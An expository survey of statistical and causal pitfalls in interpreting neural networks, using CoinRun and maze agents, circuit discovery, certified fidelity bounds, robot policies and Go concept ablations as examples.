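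More varied training levels change what an agent pursues. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level would collect them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

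### Levels used for both finding and testing

The researchers then repeated the 2020 analysis on frames from the altered levels. One feature had clearly represented coins in ordinary levels, but here coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The coin also generally received no positive attribution. The researchers called the feature results somewhat inconclusive.

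Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the 2020 study, agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that the altered levels had been used both to choose which directions to examine and to measure their attribution. A coin direction might still have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly to be chosen. He suggested choosing the directions in ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution in the altered ones.

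Hilton also noted that attribution may drop because the earlier layers respond less strongly to the coin or because the later layers make less use of that response, and he expected a mixture of both. The comparison also changed more than the position of the coin, because the network was trained on the version of CoinRun that displays velocity and the altered levels came from the version that doesn't.

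As with activation edits, researchers can address the first problem by using separate observations to find an interpretation and to test it. Suppose a researcher measures the effects of 100 directions that in fact do nothing, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of one point. The largest measured effect will be about 2.5 points on average. When the researcher measures that same direction on new observations, its effect will average zero.

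*Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies this remedy to circuits, which are parts of a network said to produce a particular behaviour. For each combination of task and model, it uses 2,000 examples for training, 2,000 for choosing a circuit and 1,000 for testing the circuit once the choice is final. All 96 chosen circuits came within 0.05 of the original model's accuracy on the examples used to choose them, but only 91 did on the test examples.

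Testing on new examples can also show that the score used to choose between candidates was a poor one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares automatically discovered circuits by their *faithfulness*, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's output when the activations in the rest of the network are replaced. In one pool of circuits, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness did worse on held-out examples in 24.4% of comparisons when the replacements were resampled activations, and in 46.2% when they were averages, with the same circuits and examples in both cases.

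Testing an interpretation on observations that weren't used to choose the feature protects against having chosen it by luck, but not against cases missing from both sets, such as levels where the coin isn't at the end.

### Averages that hide a reversal

Suppose that an edit raises some score by 1 point on 90% of observations and lowers it by 5 on the other 10%. The average effect is

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-5)=+0.4 .$$

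A researcher who reported only this average would say that the edit helps, but the average would be −2 in levels where the two kinds of observation are equally common. In the first sample, the standard deviation of the effect is 1.8, more than four times that sample's average, which is a sign that the edit doesn't work the same way everywhere.

If Δₖ is the average effect on observations of kind *k*, the effect in a new set of levels is

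$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\sum_k P_{\text{new}}(k)\,\Delta_k .$$

This lets us predict the effect for any mixture, provided that each Δₖ stays the same and no new kind of observation appears. For the maze agent, the kinds might be junctions where the cheese and the top right corner lie in the same direction and junctions where they don't.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives two examples from language models. One was a feature that seemed important for choosing between two names, but it was involved in only one of the two orders the names can appear in. The other was a steering vector whose average effect grew smoothly with its strength, but which had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of examples. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the average. It also warns against removing examples until the variance is small, because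 that would be another way of selecting a favourable result.

### How many levels are enough

The 14% failure rate that 20 successes in the maze ablations would still have allowed comes from a short calculation. If the agent fails in a share *q* of levels, the probability of 20 successes in 20 independent levels is (1 − *q*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$q=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14 .$$

Reducing this one-sided 95% limit to 1% requires 299 levels without a failure.

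Selecting one result from many tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a researcher tests 128 channels and reports one whose removal left the agent successful in all 20 levels. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the 128 candidates (the standard Bonferroni correction) raises the limit from 14% to about 32%.

The effective size of a sample can be much smaller than its number of frames. Fifty frames from one level show the same walls, so 1,000 frames from 20 levels contain less information than 1,000 frames from separate levels. *Circuit Condensation* accounts for this kind of dependence by treating its 96 runs as 32 independent cases, because each group of three runs shares a model and a dataset.

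Testing one agent on more levels is no substitute for testing agents from several training runs. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), which suggested that it followed colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that an agent's choice between the gem and the line correlated with its choice between a green line and a red one. An apparent preference for shape seems to come from the colour channel the agent happens to use to detect its target. The random start of training could therefore influence the result, and testing the same agent on more levels wouldn't reveal this.

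### Statistical guarantees for causal claims

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers write down what a causal score averages over before they measure it:

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\;I\sim\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

*X* is an input from a stated distribution 𝒟, *I* is an intervention from a stated distribution Π, and *Y* is the score, between 0 and 1. For the maze agent, 𝒟 could cover mazes with cheese anywhere, Π could cover the choice of a second maze to copy the cheese channels from, and *Y* could be 1 if the agent makes the predicted move.

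If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, a standard bound gives the margin of error

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 30 percentage points for 20 tests and 5 points for 738. Researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems good enough, which makes this margin too small. One solution spreads the permitted error over every possible stopping point, allowing 6δ/(π²*n*²) after test *n*. These amounts add up to δ, so the interval remains valid however often the researcher looks. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

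A method that adapts to how much the scores vary needs far fewer tests. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each test, he copied some activations from the run on one image into the run on another, in both the full network and the simplified one, and compared their answers. For one simplified network, the adaptive method certified at least 90% agreement with 64 tests, while the simpler bound required 1,141.

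In the same experiments, agreement depended heavily on Π. This simplified network agreed with the full one 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Either figure can have a valid confidence interval, but each measures the explanation's fidelity only for that choice of Π. Asiaee acknowledges that the method can't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism researchers care about.

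Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, which concerns whether a circuit would stay the same if the examples used to find it changed slightly. They repeat the search on many random subsamples, each of which drops every example with probability *p*, and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits. Suppose someone then changes *r* examples. A subsample that has dropped all of them, which happens with probability *pʳ*, is unaffected. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − *pʳ*, and it keeps its majority if

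$$\tau-(1-p^{\,r})\ge\tfrac12 .$$

With *p* = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this holds for up to five changes. Five changed mazes are a much smaller change than a new game with the cheese in different places. In experiments, the certified circuits also did better than ordinary ones on unusual images, such as those from shifted datasets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. It can give a similar guarantee for a range of patched values. This removes sampling error inside the region, but the region may not include the observations of interest. For example, a region of small pixel changes around one frame would not include the same maze with its cheese in another corner.

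### One decision and a whole episode

A check's coverage also depends on the number of steps. For most of the edits to chess networks, the measured effect is a change in one set of move probabilities. In a rollout, a changed move also changes the later observations, so effects can accumulate. If an edit changes one move in 100, independently at each step, the chance of at least one change in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent in a maze can usually walk back from a wrong turn, but one wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable.

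Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured how messages between language models affected their play, both in single decisions and over complete ten-round games. When the players could exchange a short message before each round, they switched between their two actions 18.9% of the time, down from 63.8%. For one model, Granite, switching over complete games fell by 73.5 percentage points. But when the researchers kept the history of a game fixed and removed only the partner's latest message, Granite's expected switching changed by less than one point. They suggest that its stability depends on earlier messages and on the course of the game, which a test of one decision holds constant.

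Lorè and colleagues also removed a direction from the activations of another model, Qwen, and switching rose from 6% to 70% in new games. The model was still confident in each round, so the edit had made it alternate rather than choose at random. They used separate sets of decisions to find and test the direction, but they didn't repeat the removal with random directions. The result therefore shows that play is sensitive to this edit, but removing some other direction might have had a similar effect. They calculated error margins for their main results by resampling whole games, because rounds within a game depend on one another.

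### Robot policies tested in rollouts

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) study networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. They accept a feature as a mechanism only if editing activations produces the expected effect in complete rollouts. One of their results shows why a test at each step may not be enough. When they replaced a network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction that captured more than 95% of the variance, success in rollouts fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

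The network plans 50 movements at a time, and this autoencoder had averaged its features over all 50, which lost the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 81% with an autoencoder that treated each movement separately and 3% with the averaging one. The few per cent of variance that an autoencoder misses can therefore contain the information most important to the robot's success.

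The researchers' central experiment tested whether the networks represent a task or merely a path through space. They recorded activations while the robot performed one task, then wrote them into the network at every step of another. In the π₀.₅ network, the arm's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes. On a physical robot, the researchers also moved the object that the arm had originally picked up. With the recorded activations written in, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

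Part of this result may have been unavoidable. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component. If the numbering starts at zero, as it does for another network in the study, these are the last two layers. Little of the network would then remain to process the new scene, so the arm would repeat the recorded movements whatever the activations represented. Random directions of the same size rarely had this effect, but that control doesn't rule out this explanation.

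A check's result also depends on which steps it counts. For a network called X-VLA, the movements followed the recorded task on 99.8% of the counted steps, but this figure leaves out the 60% of all steps where the movement was about equally similar to both tasks. Grant, Zhao and Wang also report rates that include these ties.

### Common concepts and important ones

How often an agent uses a concept does not necessarily show how much the concept matters for winning. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7×7 board and sorted their activations into 64 clusters, called concepts. A second policy chose moves using only the number of the current concept. To remove a concept, Pravetz replaced the policy's move with a random legal one whenever that concept was active.

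| Concept | Share of states | Games won after removal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 points |
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 points |

With no concepts removed, the policy won every game. Concept 47 was active about twice as often as concept 16, but removing it reduced the number of wins only about a fifth as much. Perhaps many moves are good enough in positions where concept 47 is active, while few are where concept 16 is active. Neither counting activations nor testing whether the move changes can distinguish these cases.

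Pravetz did run such a test, and assigning a different concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 interventions. The concept was the policy's only information about the board, so it was bound to influence the moves, and the figure mainly shows how often different concepts lead to different moves. The interventions also weren't all independent, because five were made in each of 500 states.

The win rates may not hold against other opponents, because beating this Go program doesn't require good play in general. In another experiment, a policy that always favoured the same action, whatever the board looked like, won 97.2% of its games against the same program. Concept 47 might matter more against a stronger one. The clusters also changed when the clustering started from a different random seed. When Pravetz tried the method on Breakout, the policy played no better than chance. Similar frames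 can fall in the same cluster even when the ball is moving in opposite directions, which call for different moves.

### Causal assumptions and unusual inputs

Joshi and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim can't be expected to hold for new inputs unless researchers state the causal assumptions that would make it carry over. The formula for Δ with the subscript "new" includes a simple assumption of this kind, that the effect on each kind of observation stays the same. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Papers commonly stated a finding from a single distribution of inputs as if it were general. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may only reflect the field's habits of speech.

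One could object that looking inside the network is most valuable for predicting what the agent will do in levels nobody has tried, and that a claim restricted to familiar levels gives this up. Anyone can watch what the agent does in ordinary levels. For example, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) judges whether a CoinRun agent intended to get the coin by whether its behaviour would adapt if the coin were somewhere else. A claim that the agent seeks coins is therefore partly a claim about unusual levels, even if nobody has generated any. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adds that in safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are cause for concern.

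The objection is right about where interpretations are most needed, but it gives no reason to trust them there. Joshi and colleagues reply similarly to researchers who would judge methods simply by success on practical test tasks. They argue that such success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same tests and fail elsewhere. Stating an assumption doesn't make it true either. Someone could have assumed that the coin feature would work the same way wherever the coin was, and the altered levels gave reason to doubt it. But a stated assumption helps researchers identify which observation to create next, and in a game they can often create it.

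The best way to choose observations depends on the claim. Searching for failures works well for testing a universal claim, since one counterexample refutes it however the researcher found it. But it gives a misleading estimate of how *often* the agent fails, unless the researcher corrects for the search. Asiaee's method makes this correction for interventions by giving less weight to those it samples too often. In his experiments, such a search was more useful for finding failures than for certifying explanations that were already accurate. With one of the simplified digit networks, it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.
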